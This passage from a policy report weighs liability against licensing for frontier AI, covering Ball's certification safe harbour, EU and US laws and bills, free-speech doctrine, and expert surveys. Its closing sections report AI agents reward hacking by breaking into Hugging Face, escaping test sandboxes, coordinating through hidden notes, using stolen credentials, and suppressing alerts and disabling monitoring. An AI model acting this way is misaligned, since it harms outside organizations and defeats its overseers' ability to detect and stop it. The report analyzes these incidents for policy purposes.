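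Ball gives several reasons for limiting lawsuits over misuse. He compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If a criminal defrauds thousands of people by phone, the victims can't sue the phone company. He also imagines a world of apes where someone discovers a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it, and asks whether the seller should pay for everything the drinkers later do with that intelligence.

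Ball's practical complaints are about the courts. Juries award very different amounts for similar injuries, and victims receive only about half of what defendants pay, compared with an estimated 85 percent in the federal program for vaccine injuries. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese startup, used models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. Ball says that if Manus injured an American, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however little it had contributed.

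The comparison with the telephone fits open-weight models better than closed ones. A model can advise a fraudster on what to say, which a phone network does not do. The developer of a closed model can watch for dangerous requests and train the model to refuse them, whereas a phone company does not listen to its customers' calls. Ball himself lists monitoring among the tasks for which only a developer can take the main responsibility. But once a developer has published a model's weights, it has no more control over their use than a phone company has over a conversation.

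### Whether compliance should excuse liability

Ordinarily, a company can lose a negligence case even if it followed every safety standard. Ball's certificate would protect the company in misuse cases unless its conduct was much worse than careless.

In the comments on Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, a reader named Cullen objected to an earlier proposal under which companies could gain protection by following voluntary industry standards. Cullen argued that the people who write such standards have a financial interest in them, so without outside pressure the standards would tend to become a rubber stamp. Private regulators under public oversight looked much better to Cullen. Ball had already argued in the same exchange that research casts serious doubt on whether the threat of lawsuits makes companies take precautions, and that random judges and juries should not decide highly technical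 matters.

Another commenter worried about victims of a user who cannot pay. If a criminal with $5,000 in the bank uses a certified model to do $10 million of damage, the victims can collect almost nothing from him, and Ball's rule would bar them from recovering anything from the developer unless its conduct had been much worse than careless.

A safe harbour can also remove the incentive to do more than the standard requires. Suppose a month after certification, an engineer finds a way past the model's safeguards that the auditors never considered. Fixing the flaw would cost $5 million and prevent $50 million of expected harm. A company liable for the harm will fix it, but a certified company would not reduce its liability by doing so, unless leaving the flaw unfixed would count as gross negligence or be grounds for revoking its certificate.

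The trillion-dollar example from Shavell's model shows how large this effect could be. Under liability alone, a developer with a 50% chance of escaping suit spends $6.2 billion on care, which leaves a 1 in 500 risk of disaster, and expects to pay another $1 billion in damages. Now suppose the disaster would come from misuse, and a certificate that requires only $5 billion of care gives complete protection from liability. The developer then cuts its spending to that amount, and the risk rises to about 1 in 150.

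The ideal standard would require $9.2 billion of care and reduce the risk to 1 in 10,000. But Ball's scheme is voluntary, and staying out would cost the developer $7.2 billion in total, so it won't accept a standard that costs more. A $7.2 billion standard would reduce the risk only to about 1 in 1,360. A voluntary safe harbour therefore improves on lawsuits in this example only if the standard costs between $6.2 billion and $7.2 billion. Below that range, the disaster would be more likely than under lawsuits.

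The weaker the threat of lawsuits, the less private regulators can ask for in exchange for removing it. If victims had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, the developer would refuse any standard that cost more than $5.6 billion. Ball expects that a certificate would also help developers sell to corporate customers, which would let the private regulators demand more. A mandatory standard would not have this limit.

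American law on medical devices offers some guidance on when a government check should replace lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a woman to sue over a failed pacemaker. The Food and Drug Administration had cleared it by comparing it with older devices, a process that averaged about 20 hours. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred a suit over a catheter that had burst in a patient's artery, because the device had gone through the agency's full approval process, which averaged 1,200 hours. Drug approval is also thorough, but Congress did not put a preemption clause like the one for devices in the law on prescription drugs, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court let a musician who had lost her arm sue the drug's maker.

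The device cases suggest that a company should get protection from liability only by passing a demanding review. Nobody yet knows what the equivalent of that 1,200-hour review would involve for frontier AI, so a complete safe harbour would be premature.

Ball offers two weaker versions. One would fully protect developers from lawsuits only when the harm was below some limit, such as $500 million of property damage. This would block lawsuits over accidents that developers can afford to pay for, but allow them over catastrophes that might bankrupt the company. It would undermine Weil's plan, which relies on lawsuits over small accidents to make companies pay for the risk of large ones.

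It would be better for courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but let victims prove otherwise. The presumption would discourage weak lawsuits, and an engineer who found a hole in the safeguards could still persuade the company to fix it, since her report might help victims win in court. Ball worries that some companies would not seek certification for so little protection. A law requiring the audits would solve that problem.

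### Europe's combination

The European Union already combines prior rules with strict liability. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to keep technical documentation, summarize their training data and adopt a copyright policy. Further duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Developers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, and must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

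Developers do not need permission to release a model, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, fine developers, and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. A company can use a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies, though Meta refused to sign it. Following the code makes it easier to deal with the Commission but does not protect a company from victims' lawsuits.

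The Commission also tried to make lawsuits easier to win. Its proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would have let courts order companies to hand over evidence about high-risk systems, and would sometimes have required courts to presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which did become law, treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone injured by a defective AI system does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If the maker withholds relevant evidence, or the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes that the product was defective. As in American negligence law, obeying the rules does not automatically defeat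 the victim's case. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data, so it would not help a customer who was merely cheated out of money by an AI sales agent.

### State laws

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Catastrophic risks include a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The attorney general can seek penalties. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois has enacted SB 315, whose main addition is a requirement for independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

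These laws can also help a plaintiff. If a developer publishes a promise to test its models for help with biological weapons and then skips the test, a victim can use the promise to show that the company knew what care was appropriate. That risk gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the published plan vague. The audits in Illinois could counter this if the auditors judge whether a plan is adequate as well as whether the company follows it.

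California also considered something close to Ball's proposal. Early versions of SB 813 would have let the state authorize private organizations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The bill stalled in 2025.

### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a frontier AI safety law by the November 2026 elections, but several members had proposed one. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire "independent verification organizations" to audit them, and a federal official would license those organizations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American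 AI Act* (2026). The draft would shield the auditors from liability, as IAPP reported, whereas Ball would shield the companies they certify. An auditor that carelessly passed a dangerous model might then owe the victims nothing, so the government would have to rely on the threat of revoking its licence.

The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills because up to eight committees would have had to consider it whole. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the original draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

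The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced on 23 July. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later retraining, according to the bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). All frontier developers would have to report serious incidents, and violations could cost up to $1 million a day each, according to the official summary (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed organization to judge continuously whether they were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the threshold for this group as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

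Companies would volunteer to work with Ball's competing private bodies, but the FRONTIER Act would require the largest companies to hire one. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal, campaigns for independent verification and welcomed the bill. It also wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Democratic Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that private audits are not enough and that the government should review the most advanced models itself, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, in the opinion newsletter Amuse on X.

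Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. This "duty of care" resembles the standard in a negligence case, but an official could enforce it before anyone was hurt. The government could also block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan reported in September that the senators had not published the bill's text and were still arguing about how much power the government should have.

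Other Democrats want to make it easier to sue AI developers, and in October a House member circulated a draft that would do so, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported.

The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

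The table groups these measures by what they would do. An asterisk marks those that are already law.

| Instrument | Measures that use it |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | EU AI Act\*, SB 53\*, RAISE Act\*, SB 315\*, Obernolte-Trahan draft, FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft |
| Outside audit | SB 315\*, SB 813 (stalled), Obernolte-Trahan draft, FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft, White House accord (voluntary) |
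| Power to stop or withdraw a model | EU AI Act\*, FRONTIER Act, Senate draft, Anthropic's draft |
| Liability to victims | EU Product Liability Directive\*, EU AI Liability Directive (withdrawn), House Democrat's October draft |
| Shield from liability | SB 813 for certified developers (stalled), Obernolte-Trahan draft for auditors |
| Preemption of state laws | Obernolte-Trahan draft, FRONTIER Act, Senate draft, Anthropic's draft |

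A preemption clause could weaken liability by accident. Most tort law is state law, and in the *Riegel* case the Supreme Court interpreted a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices as covering lawsuits as well as regulations. To combine federal checks with lawsuits, Congress would need to state explicitly that the lawsuits survive.

None of the federal measures was close to becoming law at the end of 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote. Any bill that Congress does not pass before new members take office in January 2027 must start again. Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, reported that Democrats would then control the House and that Frank Pallone was likely to chair the bill's main committee. Preemption may become harder to pass because most Democrats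 oppose weakening the state laws.

### Anthropic's draft and the judge who acts before the harm

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill in Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes rules on testing, disclosure and audits much like those in the other drafts. The bill would override state rules on the same subjects. More unusually, a court would decide whether to stop a dangerous model before anyone had suffered harm.

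Suppose an evaluator registered with the Commerce Department finds that a new model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The evaluator would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to report an "imminent" risk. If the department agreed, it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the model would have to pose a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or escape from its developer's control.

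This judge would have to predict an injury, unlike a court that awards damages, and the government would have to prove the danger. The company would get a hearing before a neutral decision-maker, which might protect it from officials with a political motive. Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

Much would depend on how the judge interpreted "imminent." The company's lawyers could reply that the government knows of no one planning an attack. If the judge agreed that an attack must be in preparation, the government would usually be too late, and certainly so if the company had already published the model's weights. If the judge decided that the model's ability to help novices was enough, the court would be acting much like a licensing agency, though only for models that the evaluators had reported.

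The FRONTIER Act has a similar difficulty because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". But according to Amuse on X, the government could impose emergency restrictions first, and courts would have only limited power to review them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

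## Whether lawyers and safety researchers really divide this way

Anthropic's draft would have a judge decide whether to stop a model, after hearing both sides and requiring proof of danger. People often say that lawyers in general think this way and prefer remedies after harm, while AI safety researchers, who try to stop AI systems from causing disasters, prefer licences. The claim is partly true, because American law has several old reasons for making the state wait. But many lawyers work with licences every day, and nobody seems to have surveyed the two professions on the question.

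### Why American law often makes the state wait

Courts decide one dispute at a time, on facts that the parties have proved. In 1916 New York's highest court held Buick liable to Donald MacPherson, who was hurt when a wooden wheel on his car collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, and at that time a manufacturer usually owed a duty of care only to its direct customers. Courts in other states gradually followed the ruling. No official had to predict which part of a car would fail. According to *The Case for Regulating After Harms Occur* in The Regulatory Review, the law professor Kyle Logue argues that companies know more than officials about how to prevent harm, and that penalties after the event make better use of what companies know.

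Many lawyers also distrust officials' power to refuse permission. In 1995 Richard Epstein, a libertarian law professor, attacked what he called the permit power, under which a legislature bans an activity and lets an agency allow it on whatever terms the agency chooses. *The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2014) quotes him calling it "a complete inversion of the proper distribution of power within a legal system" and a "racket". Ordinarily, a landowner may build a house unless somebody shows that it would harm the neighbors. If he needs a permit, he has to persuade an official first, and the official can ask for something in return. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), officials would let a couple replace their beach house only if the couple let the public walk across their beach. The Supreme Court ruled for the couple.

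A developer waiting for a licence would be in a similar position, since every week of delay would cost it money. This worry became less theoretical in 2026, when the White House refused to let Anthropic give more companies access to its Mythos model. It also persuaded OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group first, with the government approving each customer, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's framework a "de facto" licensing system and notes that the administration had not published it. A company can't prepare evidence to meet a standard it hasn't seen. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

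Some people who want prior approval share this distrust. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, supports requiring permission to release the very largest models, if the procedures are formal and hard to abuse. He objects to the White House's improvised version because companies can't plan around it and it invites corruption.

### Whether a licence would restrain speech

American courts are most hostile to permission requirements that cover speech. A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops people from publishing something, rather than punishing them afterward. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court refused to block publication. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate,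 and irreparable damage".

The government can sometimes license speech, but only with strict safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Court required the censor to act quickly and, if it wanted to ban a film, to go to court and prove its case. If AI models had the same protection, the regulator would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas licensing plans for frontier AI put the burden on the developer.

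Courts have not decided whether models are speech. The nearest precedent, which SAN compares with the events of 2026, concerns Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. The government classified strong encryption as a weapon, so he had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. A federal judge ruled that his code was speech, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed. But the appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide.

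The parts of a frontier model fit this precedent to different degrees. Engineers write, read and discuss the training program, much as Bernstein's colleagues could discuss his. No one reads the weights, so they are more like instructions to a machine. People do read the model's answers, and the Constitution protects readers as well as writers. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

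Much may also depend on what the regulator tests. Testing whether a model can break out of a secure computer concerns what the model does, and courts are fairly tolerant of rules that ignore the content of speech. But if the test is whether the model will explain how to make a pathogen, it concerns what the model writes. If a court saw that as a rule about content, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would help the government, because the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even how to settle disputes peacefully, without requiring proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any system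 that licenses them.

The speech argument can defeat lawsuits too. Two mushroom hunters trusted a published guide, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold the publisher liable, partly because of the danger to free speech. If judges treated a model's instructions like that guide, the victims of an attack that used them might recover nothing from the developer. So anyone who opposes licences because models are speech should also have doubts about much of developers' liability.

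### When a judge will act before the harm

Outside speech cases, a judge can stop a dangerous activity in advance, but usually only if the harm is probable. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court ruled that an injunction early in a case requires irreparable harm to be likely, not merely possible.

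Courts might not hear a case from private citizens who fear an AI model. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups sued because they thought the government would probably intercept their calls. The Supreme Court ruled that they could not sue because the injury they feared was not "certainly impending".

These rules make sense for most disputes, but they work badly for unlikely catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills ten million people. On average that is 10,000 deaths, yet a judge could not call the pandemic likely. Congress can set a different test for cases the government brings, but the word "imminent" in Anthropic's draft would bring back much of the problem.

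One judge did reason differently. In 1979 the government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The judge stopped the article because wrongly blocking it would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war. A newspaper then printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court reviewed the order, so the precedent is weak. The case also shows how little an order against one publisher achieves when others have the secret.

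### Lawyers who favor acting first

Epstein's argument comes from property law, and the rules on prior restraint come from constitutional law. Administrative lawyers, who specialize in government agencies, have long worked with licences for drugs, aircraft and nuclear plants.

Biber and Ruhl agree with Epstein that the permit power is vast and easy to abuse, but say that most of his critique rests on an "incomplete caricature". They see general permits, under which an agency sets conditions for a whole class of activity instead of judging each applicant separately, as a large part of the solution. For AI, an agency could publish conditions for ordinary models and review only unusual ones individually, which would give officials fewer chances to favor friends or punish enemies. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, thought that Biber and Ruhl had more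 than answered Epstein.

Scholars who study regulation as a way of changing incentives have a similar dispute. Galle's *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation* (2015) describes a consensus in favor of acting after the event, mainly because the government knows much more by then. Before the event, the government has the same trouble telling companies apart as the regulator in Shavell's model.

Galle objects that waiting can be very expensive when companies with limited liability harm outsiders, as a failing bank does when it brings down others. His simulations also suggest that gathering even modest information in advance greatly reduces the cost of treating different companies alike. According to The Regulatory Review, he also argues that managers tend to discount later penalties. For example, an executive who expects to leave in three years may not worry much about a judgment in ten.

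But Galle's examples of acting early include taxes, so someone could accept his whole argument and still oppose licences. Logue's *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016) replied that acting after harm has advantages in some settings, and that many problems need both methods. Logue also pointed out that insurance turns liability into a form of prior regulation, as Weil's compulsory insurance would.

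Legislators have often introduced licensing in response to disasters. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a liquid medicine. Its maker had dissolved the drug in a poisonous solvent and never tested the mixture for safety. Federal officials could prosecute the company only for calling the medicine an "elixir", a word that implied it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

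### If the first failure is the last

AI safety researchers who want licences doubt that the same sequence will be possible with AI. Drug regulators, car makers and courts all learn from accidents, and each accident leaves survivors who can change the rules. The first failure of a sufficiently capable model might be so destructive that nobody could correct the mistake. Filan made this point to Weil with the example of a company that destroys the world, after which it would be "too late to sue".

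A clean record is weak evidence of safety if the feared event is rare. Suppose a company releases twenty models, each with a 1 percent chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster. There is an 82 percent chance that none of them causes one. Courts would then have no case to decide, and the company could cite its record as proof of care. But a twenty-first model like the others would carry the same risk, and a more capable one might be more dangerous.

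This reasoning is strongest for a pandemic, or for a model that escapes human control and cannot be stopped. It has little force when software unfairly rejects job applicants. It is also weaker if small accidents usually come first, as Weil expects. It supports any control that works before the first failure, including compulsory insurance, so it is not enough on its own to justify licensing.

### What the surveys have measured

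*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known survey of experts on governing frontier AI, but it is now more than three years old. In April and May 2023, the researchers invited 92 experts and received 51 replies. They compared the answers of 25 people from leading AI companies, 13 academics, and 13 people from think tanks and nonprofits. The experts rated 50 statements about what the companies should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

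On average, 85 percent of respondents supported each practice, and 98 percent wanted companies to assess risks before release, test for dangerous abilities and have outsiders audit their models. They were less enthusiastic about practices that involved the government.

| What companies should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit their models | 1.8 |
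| Pause development if they find dangerous abilities | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs with the government | 1.1 |
| Notify the government before release | 0.9 |

The company employees scored telling the government about a release at only 0.5, compared with 1.5 among the academics, but the groups were so small that the difference could be chance. The low scores may not reflect distrust of officials, because the experts were no more supportive of notifying the people a model would affect (0.9) or other companies (0.4). In any case, having to tell the government about a release is a much weaker requirement than needing its permission.

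Schuett and colleagues did not ask what the law should require, or whether the experts preferred licensing to liability. They looked for people with a record in AI safety and governance, and acknowledged that they had probably favored experts they already knew. So the survey shows that in 2023 this community supported testing before release, but it doesn't show whether the community supported licensing.

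A larger survey the following year, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024), asked 76 experts how well 27 measures would work against four risks: disruption of critical services, damage to democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. Support for outside audits before release ranged from 62 to 87 percent, depending on the risk. The measure closest to a licence was limits, set by an outside body, that would immediately halt development or release if a model crossed them. Between 51 and 78 percent thought that would work.

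Support therefore varied considerably with the kind of harm, but most of the experts favored checks before release even for the risk where support was lowest. However, Uuk and colleagues assumed that the law would require these measures and that competent regulators would oversee them, and supporters of liability doubt this.

Other polls provide less evidence. CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that most of the more than 200 American computer science professors in one poll wanted a new AI agency, which would not necessarily issue licences. The National Law Review's *85 Predictions for AI and the Law in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 85 legal professionals. The survey's opening questions covered topics such as human-level AI and the future of junior lawyers. No survey found for this report had legal scholars or AI researchers choose between licensing and liability.

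The claim that the professions divide therefore rests on what some of their members write, and these writers are not a fair sample. Most people who write law review articles about AI and tort law specialize in tort law, so a reader of these articles will find many lawyers discussing lawsuits and few who spend their careers on drug approval. Filan's remark that people worried about human extinction often push for bans or regulation is only an informed impression from someone in the field.

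### Training or the harm in mind

The writers with clear positions do not sort neatly by profession, or by the harm that worries them.

| Writers | Field | Harm they stress | What they favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | Mostly computer science | Catastrophe | Licences for exceptionally capable systems |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Computer science | Misuse, and flaws shared by many products | Protecting targets instead of licensing |
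| Malgieri and Pasquale | Law | Discrimination and other violations of rights | Licences |
| Weil | Law | Catastrophe | Liability first |
| Ramakrishnan | Law | Physical injury, including catastrophe | Prior regulation, with lawsuits as a backstop |

Professional training predicts little about whether someone favours licensing or liability. The three groups of legal scholars have three different answers, and the two groups of computer scientists disagree with each other. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who proposed a licence in 2023, are both lawyers and former state attorneys general. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, has drafted a strict liability bill.

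The kind of harm a writer worries about predicts their position slightly better than their profession does, since most writers who fear catastrophe want some control before it happens. But Weil shares that fear and puts liability first, while Malgieri and Pasquale want licences for much more ordinary harms because they think some wrongs are "too serious to be recompensed ex post". Safety researchers make the same argument about a pandemic.

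Which institution a writer expects to fail is a better guide to their position than their profession. Malgieri and Pasquale expect courts to act too late and regulators to be too weak to catch violations afterwards. Weil expects officials not to know which precautions to require. Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous users to get hold of capable models whatever the licensing authority does.

Nor can training explain why Ramakrishnan changed his mind about prior regulation, because he was a law professor throughout. The models had changed.

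## Whether danger can be seen before release and traced afterwards

A licensing authority can refuse a dangerous model only if somebody recognizes the danger before release. A court can make a developer pay only if somebody notices the harm, traces it to a model and sues. Shavell's economic model combines these three conditions into a single probability. A danger may be easy to recognize before release while the harm it causes is hard to trace afterwards, or the reverse.

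One routine test before release would have caught the medicine that killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, and a single bottle was enough to identify the cause afterwards. *Certified Safe* recounts that the maker's laboratory checked the medicine for flavor, appearance and fragrance before the company shipped 633 crates. A month later, after doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, another laboratory tested it for toxicity and found the poison, and federal inspectors recovered the 234 gallons that remained. Frontier AI is harder to check at both stages, because no single test covers everything a model can do, and a criminal who has used one may leave no comparable evidence.

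### What tests before release have found

Developers' own tests have given some useful warnings. OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create biological threats, and 16 months later it reported that one of them could. A regulator following the results would have had that time to prepare. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's claim that by April 2026 one of its models had found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

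Test results have also changed releases. Anthropic first gave that model only to selected parties. In September OpenAI halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) attributed the halt to security concerns. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. In both cases the company chose the tests, interpreted the results and made the decision, whereas a licence would have required the agreement of somebody outside the company.

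Tests are much better at showing that a model has a dangerous ability than at showing that it lacks one, because a model that fails a task might succeed with better instructions, better tools or more attempts. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts on average. A developer that runs 300 trials has a 74 percent chance of never seeing it. Running 3,000 trials would reduce that chance to 5 percent, but few developers can run thousands of trials of every dangerous task. If users then made a million attempts, they would get about 1,000 dangerous results.

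The result also depends on which safeguards the developer switches off. OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In July 2026 it ran the test without the filters and other safeguards in its products, to measure the model's full ability. OpenAI argues that those safeguards would have flagged the attack that followed as unsafe. If so, a regulator would need to test the same model with the safeguards, as customers use it through a website, and without them, in case a thief takes the weights, the company publishes them, or its own engineers use the model without the safeguards.

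Models can also cheat. During ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the solutions, and they broke into its systems. OpenAI calls this kind of behavior reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score in a way the developer did not intend, and describes it as a common problem. A regulator who saw only the final scores might have credited the model with solving puzzles whose answers it had looked for elsewhere, and would have missed the more important discovery that the model could break into a company's systems.

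Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were trying to get the answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. The difference matters for licensing because a regulator has to predict whether a model that attacks outsiders during a test would also do so while working for a customer.

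Tests also depend on people being able to see what a model is doing. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general cites both findings against the company. If OpenAI's findings hold generally, a licensing authority would have the least reliable evidence about the most capable models, which are the ones it would worry about most.

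Even a reliable test can soon stop being useful. *Certified Safe* gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once the most widely used measure of frontier models. A leading model from before 2020 scored 32.4 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. By 2024 one of Google's models scored about 90 percent, the same as human experts. The exam was at first too hard to distinguish weak models from one another, and by 2024 it could hardly distinguish strong ones. A law that fixed a passing score would have needed constant revision. *Certified Safe* made better testing methods one of its three urgent recommendations, ahead of setting up the licensing system.

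### The nine weeks before the Hugging Face attack

The events at OpenAI in 2026 show that seeing a danger and acting on it are separate problems. The company's technical report gives dates for events up to 13 July and from 19 July onward.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | During training, an agent without internet access tries to break out through an internal tool that supplies software, and fails |
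| 12–13 May | Agents start leaving one another notes in the tool, and one uses a stranger's exposed access token to search Hugging Face |
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet through the tool, and around this time an OpenAI team notices some of the activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring program raises an alert, but staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the tool crash, and OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it |
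| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests after making repairs |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an unknown party |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity and then connects it to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

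The agent first tried to break out during an ordinary spreadsheet task, not a hacking test. It needed files from the internet but had no access to them. OpenAI had unintentionally made the task impossible, and the agent kept looking for a way to complete it.

By the time of the attack, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought were isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had seen unauthorized internet access around 26 May, more than six weeks before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. It acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signs could have triggered a quicker response. In early July, the managers responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board or did not understand its significance.

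To prevent the attack, an outside regulator would have needed the internal alerts as they came in and the power to stop the run on 27 June, two weeks earlier. Better tests alone would not have been enough, because a regulator that received only a finished report on the model's abilities would have seen none of these warnings.

### How long disclosure took

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several such incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. In one case, a malicious software package ran on 15 outside systems. The three models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one for internal use.

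IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports, citing the state's complaint, that OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data in June from Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it in September.

After these incidents OpenAI strengthened its security, but on 20 September another agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened.

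| Incident | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' first successful break-out to the internet | By 26 May | By 26 August | Up to about 92 days |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | From 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI models' access to the Australian portal | June | September | 63 to 121 days |
| Anthropic models' breaches of three organizations | From April | 30 July | 91 to 120 days for the earliest |
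| OpenAI agent's contact with an outside chatbot | 20 September | By 25 September | Up to 5 days |

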